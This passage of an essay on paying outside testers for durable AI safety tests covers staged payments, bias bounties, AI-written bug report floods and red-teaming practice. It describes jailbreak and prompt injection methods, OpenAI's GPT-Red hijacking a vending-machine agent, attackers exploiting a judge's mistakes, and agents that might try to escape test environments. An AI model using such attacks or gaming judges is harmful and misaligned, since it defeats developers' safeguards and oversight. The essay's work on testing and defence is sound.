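In an invented example, the buyer pays $5,000 at once and another $5,000 at each of the next three releases that the test survives. A test with a 50% chance of surviving each release earns $5,000 + $5,000 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125) = $9,375 on average. A test with a 5% chance earns about $5,263.

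The better test is ten times as likely to survive each release but earns only 78% more, because the buyer pays most of the expected money on acceptance. Someone who could produce the weaker test in half the time would earn more per day from it. The buyer can widen the gap in earnings by moving money to the later payments. With $1,000 on acceptance and $10,000 at each release, the better test earns $9,750 on average and the weaker one $1,526.

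The author then carries more of the risk. Half the people who write good tests would receive only $1,000, which pays for four days' work at the $250 a day used in earlier examples, compared with 20 days for the original $5,000. A buyer could reasonably set the first payment to cover the work on a competent submission and treat the rest as a bonus for durability. The buyer must also keep up to $15,000 in reserve for every accepted test, although it expects to spend less.

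### Why the failure should not have to persist

Buyers of software exploits use the obvious standard, which is whether the attack still works. Tsyrklevich (2015), in *Hacking Team*, examined the leaked emails of the Milan company of that name, which sold surveillance software to governments. In October 2013 the company bought an Adobe Flash exploit from a freelancer, Vitaliy Toropov, for $45,000. It agreed to pay $20,000 at once and the rest over the next two months, provided Adobe had not patched the flaw.

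Those terms suit a buyer who wants to use the flaw, because the seller loses money if the software's maker learns about it. Toropov's next exploit was so similar to the first that Hacking Team worried one patch would fix both flaws. He replied that, in his experience, Adobe never found similar bugs. Adobe patched the first flaw in April 2015 and did not find the other until Hacking Team's emails leaked.

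An AI developer that paid while a failure persisted would give its testers the same reason to keep quiet. Suppose a tester discovers that the bookshop's assistant reveals endings whenever a customer turns the request into a game. If the tester reports only pub quizzes, the shop may block quizzes but not crosswords, leaving a 50% chance that the failure survives each release. If a full explanation lowers that chance to 5%, the tester's expected payment falls from $9,375 to $5,263, a loss of $4,112. The shop also has a bad incentive, because it can end the payments by blocking only the exact requests in the test.

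The standard should therefore apply to the test. If the repaired assistant reveals no endings, the tester should still be paid as long as the test detects the failure in a model known to have it. The tester can then explain the general cause without losing money. The shop could also pay extra for an explanation that leads to a broad repair, as Microsoft offered extra money for a defence submitted with an attack.

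Another kind of staged contract pays for upkeep. The US Department of Justice describes one in a criminal case against Williams, a former manager at a US defence contractor, who sold stolen exploit components to a Russian broker. The broker agreed to pay him an initial sum, then periodic sums for follow-on support. The contracts were worth up to $4 million, of which Williams received $1.3 million. A lawful buyer could use the same structure to pay a test's author to keep it compatible with new models, whether or not anyone has repaired the failure.

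### What a test should have to show

| Condition for the next payment | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The test finds failures in models its author has not seen | The author loses nothing when the buyer repairs its own model | Fewer new models fail as developers make repairs |
| The test catches an old failure that has returned | The buyer avoids releasing a faulty model | The failure may never return |
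| The test tells models apart | Customers can compare products | The author earns nothing once every model is safe |
| Other developers adopt the test | The buyer cannot easily deny that it is useful | Adoption is slow and favours well-known authors |

The best main condition for payment is that a test works on models its developer has not seen. Google already checks new fuzzers on benchmarks hidden from their authors, and a buyer of AI tests could similarly keep a held-out set of models. The set might include older versions of the buyer's product, models with downloadable weights, and copies deliberately trained to fail. The older versions and faulty copies ensure that there are always flaws for a good test to detect, even after every developer has repaired its current model.

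The set also needs models without the failure, or a test that flagged every model would pass. Suppose the buyer uses six models with the failure and four without it, and requires the test to flag at least five of the six and no more than one of the four. A test that flagged models by coin flip would pass about 3% of the time. The buyer should replace some of the models between releases, because each result gives the test's author some information about them.

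Payment for catching a returned failure works better as a bonus than as the only payment. If each release has a 10% chance of bringing the old failure back, there is a 73% chance that it will not return in three releases, and whoever wrote an excellent regression test would then earn nothing. The buyer can avoid leaving this to luck by training a copy of each new model to have the failure and checking whether the test detects it.

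Any condition about telling models apart has to state the number of runs. If one assistant reveals an ending in 5% of replies and another in 10%, 60 replies from each would include about three failures for the first and six for the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 600 independent replies from each, the counts would be about 30 and 60, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

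### How the developer's repair affects the test

A test's useful life depends partly on what the developer does with it. If the developer only blocks one reported sentence, the rest of the test stays useful, but training the model on every request in the test can make a score of zero meaningless.

A more thorough response is to generate variants of a reported attack and train a defence on them. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this approach with six kinds of jailbreak and three language models. For each kind, a language model took one or a few successful examples and wrote 1,000 attempts in the same style aimed at other forbidden requests. The team used these attempts and harmless requests to build five defences.

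The best defence was a retrained classifier that screened users' prompts. After seeing one example of each kind of jailbreak, it cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6% and that of unseen, altered versions by 93.6%, while refusing only slightly more harmless requests. A filter that looked for patterns in the text also worked well on attacks of the same kind, but its effectiveness dropped much more on the altered versions. Generating more variants from each example greatly improved the results.

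The remaining 6.4% can still matter. If an altered attack originally worked half the time, it would now work about 3% of the time, and an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have a 48% chance of succeeding at least once. Peng and colleagues also fixed the altered versions in advance, and adaptive attacks would probably do better.

These results weaken the case for paying a tester to write many similar prompts. A developer that only wants to fix the problem may need just one good example, because it can generate the rest itself. The tester's additional prompts are more useful for checking the fix, but only if the developer keeps them out of training. The bookshop could train on variants of the quiz and crossword requests and hold back all the riddles. If the assistant then stopped revealing endings in riddles, the shop would have evidence that the fix worked beyond the kinds of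 requests used in training. It could keep the riddles as a regression test for later versions.

A contract for delayed payment should require the developer to set aside part of the test before training begins. If the developer trains on the whole test for a good reason, such as stopping a dangerous attack quickly, it should buy out the author's remaining payments at a price agreed beforehand, since its decision has made the test useless for measuring later models.

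### Bias bounties that include the repair

In the schemes above, the tester supplies evidence and the developer decides what to do about it. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, propose that the tester also submit a repair, which the developer builds into its model automatically. They designed the framework for models that make predictions, such as whether a person has a job, and for errors that fall mainly on particular groups.

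Suppose the bookshop has a program, f, that predicts whether answering a request would give away an ending, and that f is wrong on 10% of requests.

1. The shop lets hunters examine f and sets aside a collection of labelled requests that they cannot see.
2. A hunter submits two programs. One, g, picks out a group of requests, in this case crosswords. The other, h, makes better predictions for that group.
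3. The shop uses its secret requests to calculate the group's share of all requests times the reduction in error. If crosswords make up 20% of requests, and f is wrong on 30% of them and h on 10%, the result is 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.04. The shop accepts the submission if this exceeds a minimum it has set.
4. The shop uses h for crosswords from then on and f for everything else. The overall error falls by four percentage points, to 6%.
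5. After each new correction, the shop checks the groups from earlier ones. A correction for teachers' requests might make predictions about crosswords worse, because some teachers ask for crosswords. The shop would then send all crosswords back to whichever earlier version handled them best, and repeat the check.
6. The shop pays in proportion to the improvement. At $1,000 per percentage point, the crossword hunter earns $4,000.

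The shop can owe at most $10,000 in total, because the error starts at 10% and cannot fall below zero. If the shop accepts only corrections that reduce the overall error by at least half a percentage point, it can accept at most 20 corrections. By the end, either the program makes the best possible predictions from the available data, or no participant can show where it falls short by more than a small margin.

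Hunters have to supply g because a list of mistakes could be a few unlucky cases that they picked out, while g defines a group that the shop can look for in its secret data. They also have to supply h, which proves that better predictions are possible for the group they found. Predictions can't be improved for some groups, such as blurry photographs in face recognition.

The secret data can last through many submissions because hunters learn only whether the shop has accepted each one. Under the framework's formula, going from a thousand submissions to a million requires about 65% more data if the shop tolerates a 5% chance of error. But halving the smallest improvement the shop wants to detect requires eight times as much data.

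The promise that corrections won't make earlier groups worse is approximate. A group's error may rise by up to ε divided by the group's share of the data, where ε is the smallest overall improvement the shop promises to accept. If ε is one percentage point, the error on crosswords could rise by five points. For a group that makes up 2% of requests, the limit is 50 points, which is almost no protection. The promise also covers only groups already named in an accepted submission.

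Globus-Harris and colleagues tried a simplified version with 83 students in 2022. One of the most successful teams reduced its model's error from 27.96% to 16.68% through 15 corrections. The first two, one for men and one for women, produced 97% of the improvement. Together they covered everyone in the data, so the team had in effect replaced the whole model. If the organisers had paid in proportion to improvement, the team would have earned 3% of its money from the 13 later, more specialised corrections. Some of those small gains may also have been luck, because students saw their results on the checking data after every attempt.

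*Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger trial that followed in 2023. Forty-five student teams made 6,914 submissions to improve a model that predicted income, and earned points in proportion to how much they reduced its error. Only 20 led to accepted updates. One team had automated its search and sent in 45% of all submissions. The shared model finished about 0.01% ahead of the best model any single team built. The trial shows that the procedure can work, but the students received no money, so it gives little idea of how paid hunters would respond.

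The framework would be difficult to apply directly to jailbreaks because it measures a problem by how often it occurs in the company's data, and ordinary customers almost never write jailbreaks. A dangerous attack would therefore receive almost no weight. The company could use a collection of attacks as its data instead, but attackers would move on to methods outside the collection. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth acknowledge a related limit: their method can't correct problems caused by gathering the wrong data.

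The check in step 5 is easier to adopt. Before releasing a repair for one kind of jailbreak, a developer could rerun the tests for every earlier kind and restore the previous safeguard wherever results got worse. It could pay the hunter only after the repair passed, as long as failures caused by the developer's own engineering did not count against the hunter.

### Deciding the reward in hindsight

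A release-by-release contract has to define success in advance, whereas retroactive funding leaves that decision until later. Matuschak explains in *Retroactive public goods funding* that people are often much surer of a project's value in hindsight, so a funder can promise to reward whatever turns out to be useful. Optimism, an organisation that builds on the Ethereum blockchain, developed the idea with Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin.

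Optimism's first round, in 2021, divided $1 million among 58 projects, an average of about $17,000 each. Twenty-two people decided the awards by vote (Buterin, 2021, *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1*). According to *RetroPGF/RF Evolution & Numbers*, the round rewarded contributions made before any formal incentives existed. It could therefore test whether voters could recognise good work, but not whether the prospect of a reward would lead people to do more of it.

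Later rounds also had trouble recognising useful work. *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding*, a post on Optimism's forum, concludes that the very large rounds of 2023 turned into popularity contests and that annual rounds gave feedback too slowly. It adds that Optimism had struggled to measure whether the funding worked. According to Optimism, the 20% of applications that generated the most fees for the network received only 5% of the rewards in the third round. Voters had mostly favoured projects that served Ethereum in general.

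Other blockchain organisations have still copied the method. In *Retroactive Funding*, Owocki (2026) describes its spread to Filecoin, Celo and Pocket Network and calls it the most widely adopted new way of funding public goods. His article appeared on the site of Gitcoin, which runs funding rounds itself. In *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues count more than $150 million distributed through this and other methods over six years, but they consider it unresolved when to pay, whose preferences should count and how to measure results.

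A fund for AI safety tests could avoid some of Optimism's difficulties by judging one kind of test at a time, perhaps every six months, and by giving the judges each test's results on held-out models. It could then reward a test that no published standard covered. But testers would have to start work without knowing what they might earn, as they do with OpenAI's discretionary awards. A developer could promise fixed payments at each release and keep a smaller retroactive fund for tests the standards didn't cover.

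### Testers who need the money now

Many testers cannot wait a year to be paid. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) describes a similar problem in the exploit trade. An exploit for a widely used product can take six to eighteen months of full-time work, and companies that depend on one or two sales a year go through long periods without income. A single faulty exploit could bankrupt some small firms.

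An acceptance payment that covers the author's time removes much of this difficulty. The author could also sell the right to the later payments. *Retroactive Funding Ecosystem* (Owocki, 2026) argues that investors will fund work in advance if they believe the later rewards will arrive. In the invented example, the later payments on the better test are worth $4,375 on average, and an investor might offer $3,000 for them. Investors would worry that authors were selling only their weaker tests, so an author might get a better price by keeping a share.

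Toropov suggested another solution before selling his third exploit to Hacking Team. He asked for full payment at once and promised a free replacement if the flaw was patched within two months. The company insisted on instalments, but when a patch arrived within a month, he provided the replacement anyway. A developer could pay a trusted tester in full on similar terms, with an obligation to repair or replace any test that failed the standard within a year. This would suit testers who expect to work for the developer again, since a stranger could take the money and disappear.

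### A payer who also judges the result

The developer decides how to repair its model, whether to train on the test and whether the test still meets the standard. It saves money each time it decides that the test no longer does. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025), a review of existing programmes and research, describes a similar potential conflict of interest when companies run their own bias bounties, and notes that they also have little incentive to use the results.

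Bounties for cryptocurrency software offer a partial precedent. In September 2023, Immunefi, a platform that runs many of them, introduced vaults where projects can deposit reward money in advance (The Block's *Immunefi launches on-chain vaults in first milestone to decentralizing bug bounty platform* (2023)). A deposit shows hunters that the money exists, but it does not guarantee payment if the project alone can release it.

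Immunefi therefore added binding arbitration with the London Chamber of Arbitration and Mediation, for disputes between projects and hunters over whether a bug is valid, how severe it is or what it should earn. Tech.eu's *The bug-bounty court bringing order to DeFi* (2025) calls it the first formal mechanism for such disputes. Greenberg Traurig (2025), the law firm that helped write the rules, says decisions can be enforced both through the vault and outside it. But Clifford Chance's *LCAM launches Blockchain Expedited Arbitration Rules* (2025) says only that an arbitrator can "possibly" release the money, and finds the platform's exact role in the rules unclear. Immunefi says its own mediators already settle the overwhelming majority of disputes, so few should need an arbitrator.

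When an AI developer accepts a test, it could deposit the $15,000 for later payments with an independent organisation. That organisation could keep the held-out models, run the test on agreed dates and release the money if the test passed. Most of these decisions would be simpler than an argument about severity, because the contract would state the number of runs and the required score. People would still have to settle disputes about the automated judge or whether the developer had secretly trained on the test. The cost of this arrangement would be hard to justify for a $500 prompt.

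### Dividing the credit and choosing the dates

A test that lasts for three releases may end up with several authors. One person might find the failure, another write the generator and a third adapt it to new models. Optimism's third round shows how a funder can divide rewards badly. Its largest award, 660,000 of Optimism's tokens, went to a project with more than 100 full-time contributors. That works out to about 6,000 tokens per contributor, while the 112 people who applied as individuals received an average of about 15,000.

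Measuring each person's added value, as in the bias-bounty framework, still favors whoever arrives first. It is probably easier to agree on shares when the buyer accepts the test. The original authors might receive 70% of each later payment, with the other 30% reserved for whoever keeps the test working. If nobody else is needed, the authors can collect the full payment.

Frequent releases cause a different problem by raising the expected payment for the same test. OpenAI's biology bounty covered GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-5.6 in July, and at that pace three releases would take nine months. Suppose a test has a 50% chance of remaining useful for a year. With yearly releases, its author would expect the $9,375 in the original example. With quarterly releases, the test would have about an 84% chance of surviving each one, and the author would expect about $15,700. A developer could also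 end the contract early by counting minor updates as releases. The buyer could avoid both problems by running the test on fixed dates, such as 6, 12 and 18 months after acceptance, each time on the newest major model and the held-out set.

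## Screening reports and dividing work when AI does the testing

Staged payments and held-out models only help with findings that somebody has read, checked and accepted. AI has greatly increased that work, because a tester can now produce a polished report in minutes while the developer still needs hours to check whether it is right. Developers have also built automated attackers that find ordinary failures without a bounty. Both changes make a single prompt from an outsider less valuable, so developers have to reconsider what to pay people to do.

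### How curl's bounty ended

curl is a free program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and televisions. Daniel Stenberg leads the small team that maintains it. Its bounty opened in April 2019 and paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, as the website CoClaw recounts from Stenberg's posts. By July 2025, only about 5% of that year's reports were genuine. Each one occupied three or four members of a seven-person security team for between half an hour and three hours.

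That comes to 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report. With one genuine report in 20, the team spent 30 to 240 hours for every real vulnerability. Even at $40 an hour, the lowest estimate is $1,200, about as much as the average reward.

Stenberg tried less drastic remedies before the curl bug bounty closed on 31 January 2026. According to LWN, he asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Bans failed because anyone could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only a little. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) called the closure "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting".

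The quality of reports improved after curl closed its bug bounty. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that in April curl was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, fabricated reports had almost disappeared, and the share of confirmed vulnerabilities had recovered to 15% or 16%. Closing the bounty may have driven away people who only wanted a quick payment. But AI models also improved over the same months, so curl's experience doesn't show how much the closure achieved.

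Better reports also take longer to assess. Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) put the time at hours to days per issue. His weekly email of 24 October 2026 says the curl team was receiving about ten reports a day. At the old minimum of 1.5 hours each, assessing them would take at least 15 hours a day. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to file reports of low or medium severity in public, so that outsiders can help assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says this won't reduce the work but may spread it among more people.

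A batch of reports from November shows that AI still misjudges how serious a flaw is. Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, which searches open-source projects for flaws, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found nothing wrong in three. The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. The scanner had found a real fault in 41 of 45 cases but had greatly overstated how much the faults mattered. Part of the gap arose because the curl team had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

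### Google and GitHub change their terms

The open-source rewards that Google froze in October had ranged from $100 to $31,337. Poireault quotes Google as saying that "the vast majority" of the automated submissions were not valid. Google plans to change the programme's format and expects to give an update in the first quarter of 2027.

This seems to contradict Stenberg's account, but part of the difference may come from how reports are counted. When curl confirms 15% of reports as vulnerabilities, many of the other 85% still describe a real bug. A bounty program that pays only for vulnerabilities would count all 85% as invalid. Google had also received plainly false reports, and its complaints in March included reports with invented details of how to trigger a flaw, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026).

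Other programmes stopped paying for different reasons. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended its rewards because of illegitimate AI-generated reports, according to heise online's *Due to AI*. HackerOne said the Internet Bug Bounty, which funds rewards for open-source projects, paused because people were finding flaws faster than projects could repair them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Better screening would help Nextcloud, but the projects the Internet Bug Bounty covers need more people to make repairs.

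GitHub kept its bounty but split it into two programmes from 27 July 2026. Anyone can report to the public one, while a private "VIP" programme pays about three to four times as much. GitHub (2026) says it wants to reduce "noise" and give its best researchers more attention.

| Severity | Public reward | VIP reward | Findings needed to qualify for VIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 7 |
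| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | 1 |

GitHub's public bug bounty rates are at most half of what they were. A critical flaw previously earned $20,000 to more than $30,000, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). GitHub tells researchers they will earn more by submitting better reports rather than more reports. The VIP tier's entry rules only partly support this, because seven low-severity findings, worth $1,750 in total, qualify a researcher just as one critical finding does. Because each severity level has a fixed price, only GitHub's discretionary bonuses can reward breadth.

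### Why testers send unchecked reports

*Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) modelled this problem before AI could write convincing reports. A hunter who suspects a flaw can check it first or submit it unchecked. Checking takes the hunter's time, but the company gets most of the benefit because it has fewer false reports to read.

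Suppose an AI tool gives a hunter 100 suspected flaws, of which five are real and would earn $500 each. Checking each one costs the hunter $20, and triage costs the company $100 per report. A hunter who submits everything unchecked earns $2,500 and costs the company $10,000 in triage. A hunter who checks everything first and submits only the real flaws earns $500 after costs, and the company spends $500 on triage. Checking would save the company $9,500 but cost the hunter $2,000, so the hunter has no reason to do it.

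A company can exclude hunters whose reports are often wrong, or limit how many reports each person may send. GitHub does both. HackerOne, which hosts its bounty, scores people on the quality of their past reports, and those below GitHub's required score get up to four initial submissions. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags propose rewarding validation itself, so that each hunter can choose how much checking is worthwhile. In the example, the company could add $450 to each reward for hunters whose reports are nearly all valid. The careful hunter would then earn $2,750, and the company would still save $7,250.

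### What each screen would reject

A screen that removes bad reports can also remove good ones that look strange. Suppose a tester notices that the bookshop's assistant never reveals an ending in a single reply, but in one out of five long conversations it gives the ending away through a series of harmless-looking hints. The finding is unusual, but it is also general because it holds for most novels, and the shop would want to buy a test for it.

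A working proof is the most common requirement. GitHub asks for a demonstration of what an attacker could achieve and rejects reports that only describe what might happen. The bookshop's tester could meet this standard with a recording of the whole conversation and instructions for repeating it. A screenshot of one reply, the kind of evidence Nextcloud requests, would show nothing wrong.

Demonstrations have also become a weaker screen because AI can write them. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, says that a good demonstration used to be complicated for a reporter to produce and now takes "a prompt or two". OSS-Scanner supplied demonstrations with its 45 reports, but only five of the reports described vulnerabilities. A demonstration still filters out invented failures, but someone has to judge whether a real failure matters.

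A reproducibility threshold that required success in half of all attempts, as OpenAI's rule for prompt injection does, would reject the bookshop finding. The shop could instead set a threshold for the whole family of conversations, such as at least ten revealed endings in 100 conversations about different novels. This finding would then pass more than 99% of the time, while a fluke that occurs in 2% of conversations would almost never pass.

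Testers could also pay a deposit that they lose if reviewers reject their report. Suppose a cheap AI-written report has a 5% chance of earning $500. Its expected value is $25, so a deposit of about $26 would make submitting it unprofitable. If better tools raise the chance to 15%, the deposit has to rise to about $88. Suppose the bookshop's tester is sure of the finding but thinks the reviewers have only a 30% chance of understanding it. The $88 deposit would cut the tester's expected payment from $150 to about $88, before counting any work. The shop would also profit from each rejection if it kept the deposits, so an independent organisation should hold them and refund anyone who reported in good faith.

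Reputation scores discourage strange findings in a less obvious way. A newcomer whose reports each have a 15% chance of acceptance has a 52% chance of having none of their first four accepted. Established testers can protect their scores by reporting only what reviewers already recognise. Programmes also disagree about which findings count. GitHub generally holds users responsible for prompt injection through material they chose to give an AI tool, whereas OpenAI pays for some injections that hijack a user's agent. Reviewers could reduce the damage by closing unfamiliar but well-documented reports without affecting the tester's score.

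Invitations work well if the organiser knows whom to invite. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the best performer on the company's original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. An organiser choosing by technical qualifications would probably have missed that person. Organisers can find such people through an open contest and then invite them to private work.

Automatic grading is the screening method most likely to miss the bookshop finding. A judge that grades one reply at a time would pass every hint, and even one that grades the whole conversation may check only for failures described in its instructions. The shop can use such a judge to decide which reports people read first, but should not let it reject reports without human review. If 2% of the automatic rejections were valuable, reading a random 100 of them would give the shop an 87% chance of finding at least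 one.

### What GPT-Red can do

OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, is a version of its GPT-5.5 model trained mainly to carry out prompt injections. OpenAI trained it with about as much computing power as it uses for the same stage of training its main models, and calls this the largest documented training run for safety.

GPT-Red learns to attack through self-play, competing against several defending models so that both sides improve. In each round, it receives a defender, a task the defender is working on and a harmful goal, such as leaking private data. GPT-Red can change one piece of material the defender will read, and it can test drafts before submitting a final attack. Automatic checks disqualify attacks that alter anything a real attacker could not reach. GPT-Red earns a reward if its attack succeeds, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original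 task.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. Training against many defenders encouraged it to look for each one's weaknesses. OpenAI reports that attacks from an early version of the attacker often failed on models other than their target, so a large collection of them is not necessarily a durable test.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection contest, using GPT-5.1 as the target. With a single attempt, the ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human contestants, and GPT-Red did much better than both. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine business in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals, including getting the agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents.

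The company then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked the new model in the contest scenarios, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. The contest's original human attacks, which were aimed at older models, all failed, though a grading error made one look like a success. On several other sets of attacks and tasks that OpenAI kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks.

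Given these results, a large developer should pay much less for another ordinary injection. The bookshop could not afford to train its own GPT-Red, but it could ask a general model to attack its assistant, and GPT-5.5's performance suggests that this would replace much of the simplest human work.

### Work that still needs people

OpenAI cautions that GPT-Red is not better than people at everything, because people may find new situations or kinds of attack that it would not. It has also had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks. It might miss a failure like the bookshop's slow leak.

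A developer could run its automated attacker first, several times and with a fixed budget, then pay testers more for failures it did not find. GitHub's old bounty for code queries had a similar condition. Testers will use AI tools too, and curl already receives duplicate reports from people running the same tools. The higher reward would give testers a reason to look elsewhere. It would also tempt them to submit obscure failures that no automated attacker had targeted, so they should have to explain where each failure would matter.

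People can also supply realistic settings. OpenAI's staff adapted most of GPT-Red's practice tasks from existing ones and decided which material GPT-Red could change and what harm it should cause. Someone who works in a bookshop or a hospital knows which documents staff paste into an assistant, who can edit them and which mistakes would be serious. Without such knowledge, an automated search can end up testing situations that never arise. Stenberg complains that AI tools keep finding combinations of curl's options that nobody is likely to use.

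The third job is checking the judge. In one of OpenAI's exercises, the rules prohibited emojis and symbols. An attacking model asked for a reply in Chinese, and the judge counted the Chinese characters as a violation. An attacker that earns points for such mistakes will keep looking for them. People can find them by reading a sample of results, and a developer could pay testers a separate reward for reporting the judge's mistakes instead of exploiting them.

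Skilled people can also check what AI tools find before anyone else has to read it. Engineers at the security company Aisle searched curl's code with AI tools for about a year, which led to 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group had found. The bounty had produced 87 in nearly seven years. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Aisle had much better tools than most of the earlier hunters. But Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, credits both the accuracy of the findings and the skilled people behind them, and Aisle's staff also contributed dozens of changes to the code. A developer could similarly pay a small team for a year's work, including validation, instead of paying for each report.

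### How the request changes the findings

Whoever writes the instructions also influences what people and machines find. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some named one specific danger, while others asked only for bad behaviour.

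The team then took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. For example, the broadest version for physical harm named only that category, the next named loss of life, and the narrowest added a particular weapon. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks for each of the 45 resulting sets of instructions and used them against five models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Another model judged the 20,812 usable results.

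| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Broad, intermediate or narrow description of the harm | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium or long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| With or without examples | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With or without a definition of harm | 15.1%, 18.7% |

The effect of adding detail to the instructions varied widely by kind of harm. More detail steadily lowered success for physical harm and for harm to people's autonomy, but the narrowest instructions worked best for psychological harm. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a well-guarded danger makes models refuse, and that a narrow request can also leave the attacker with too few ideas. Changing the kind of harm altered the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, close to the 1.31 for changing the target model.

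The evidence about examples and definitions is weaker. The team deliberately varied the harm and the level of detail, but examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so texts with examples may have worked better for some other reason. The attackers were also AI models, though a second set of attacks from a more capable model showed the same patterns. People might respond differently, and a definition that makes an AI attacker refuse would probably not deter a paid tester.

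Success rates also don't measure whether findings are new or general. An example may raise the rate because the attacker copies it, which would give a sponsor more attacks but fewer ideas. The bookshop could therefore divide its budget between two requests. The first, without examples, could be for any way the assistant might spoil a customer's enjoyment of a book, and might uncover the slow leak. The second, with examples, could be for endings revealed in puzzles, so that the shop could measure a known problem thoroughly. Both would still need a clear definition of what earns payment, even if that lowers the number of successes.

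The shop should also publish the request with the results. If the shop asked only about puzzles and nobody reported a slow leak, that is very weak evidence that the assistant has no such problem. Feffer and colleagues recommend describing the main features of the instructions when the full text would be dangerous to release.

### Finding and training testers

Gray Swan's 2025 rules required handwritten attacks. Kahn reports that in the new version of Gray Swan's Arena, which opened in October 2026, a person must drive each AI agent under test. Anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent is banned from that contest and later ones. This is mainly a safety measure, since an agent might try to escape the simulated environment, but it also limits how much one person can do by leaving agents to run unattended.

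Fredrikson says fewer people are now able and willing to test the leading models. In 2024 a contestant could get past a chatbot's safeguards with clever writing, often within minutes on the weaker models. Testing an agent now means setting up web pages, files and tools, which takes more technical skill. The Arena's community has stayed at about 15,000 people, but Fredrikson says it would be shrinking without Gray Swan's hard work to keep members engaged. Membership is a poor measure of how many people can do this harder testing. Gray Swan also sells testing, so it benefits if skilled testers seem scarce.

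Automated attackers could make the shortage worse by taking over the simple jobs people used to learn on. GitHub presents its public bounty as a route into the private one, but it has cut the public rewards and now gives merchandise instead of money for minor reports that lead to a small improvement. At $250 for a low-severity flaw, a beginner who needs three days to find one earns about $83 a day. Many will give up before they find the seven flaws that would qualify them for higher pay.

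Gray Swan's new Arena offers challenges for beginners between major contests, awards certificates, and invites the best performers to do paid testing work. Fredrikson believes an undergraduate without a technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience. If so, training could enlarge the pool of testers within a reasonable time, whereas higher rewards alone, as in Google's bounty, may mostly attract people who already have the skills.

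A developer could pay beginners to check judges and rerun old attacks on new models. This work needs care more than originality, and it would teach them what real failures look like. The developer could measure their accuracy by mixing in replies that experts had already labelled, then offer the most reliable people paid time to investigate a problem they choose. Beginners hired this way would have a record that reviewers trusted before they submitted their first unusual finding.

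## Access, secrecy and who pays for shared tests

After accepting a finding, a developer has to decide who else may see it. Few outsiders need a prompt that works on a single product, but a durable test could help every company that builds similar models. This affects how much any one company will pay for the test and how secret it wants the results to be.

### Why each buyer pays too little

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. A durable test partly fits this description. Suppose five bookshops run similar assistants, and the generator from the earlier examples would save each of them $10,000. Its author needs a reward of $27,800. No shop would pay that alone, although together they would save $50,000. If all five split the cost, each pays $5,560 and saves a net $4,440. But a shop that gets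 the generator without paying saves the full $10,000, and the other four still gain by paying $6,950 each, so every shop has a reason to wait for the others to pay.

The shops could withhold the generator from those that don't pay, but then some customers would go unprotected. Unlike most public goods, a test can also lose its value when it is widely shared, because each shop with a full copy might leak it or train its assistant on it.

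Rethink Priorities applies the same argument to safety bounties in general, since much of their value goes to people other than the organiser. One interviewee disagreed, arguing that developers already have enough reason to prevent misuse of their models. Rethink Priorities expects market forces to produce some spending on preventing misuse, though less than society would want, and even less on preventing models from pursuing goals their developers never intended.

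A developer may also prefer to keep findings about its own model private. Companies like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this gives developers a reason to understate the severity of a jailbreak. They also cite legal scholars who warn that a written record of a risk could help someone sue the developer for negligence. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Either fear of liability or an overworked safety team could explain why xAI didn't respond further.

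### What paid testers sign

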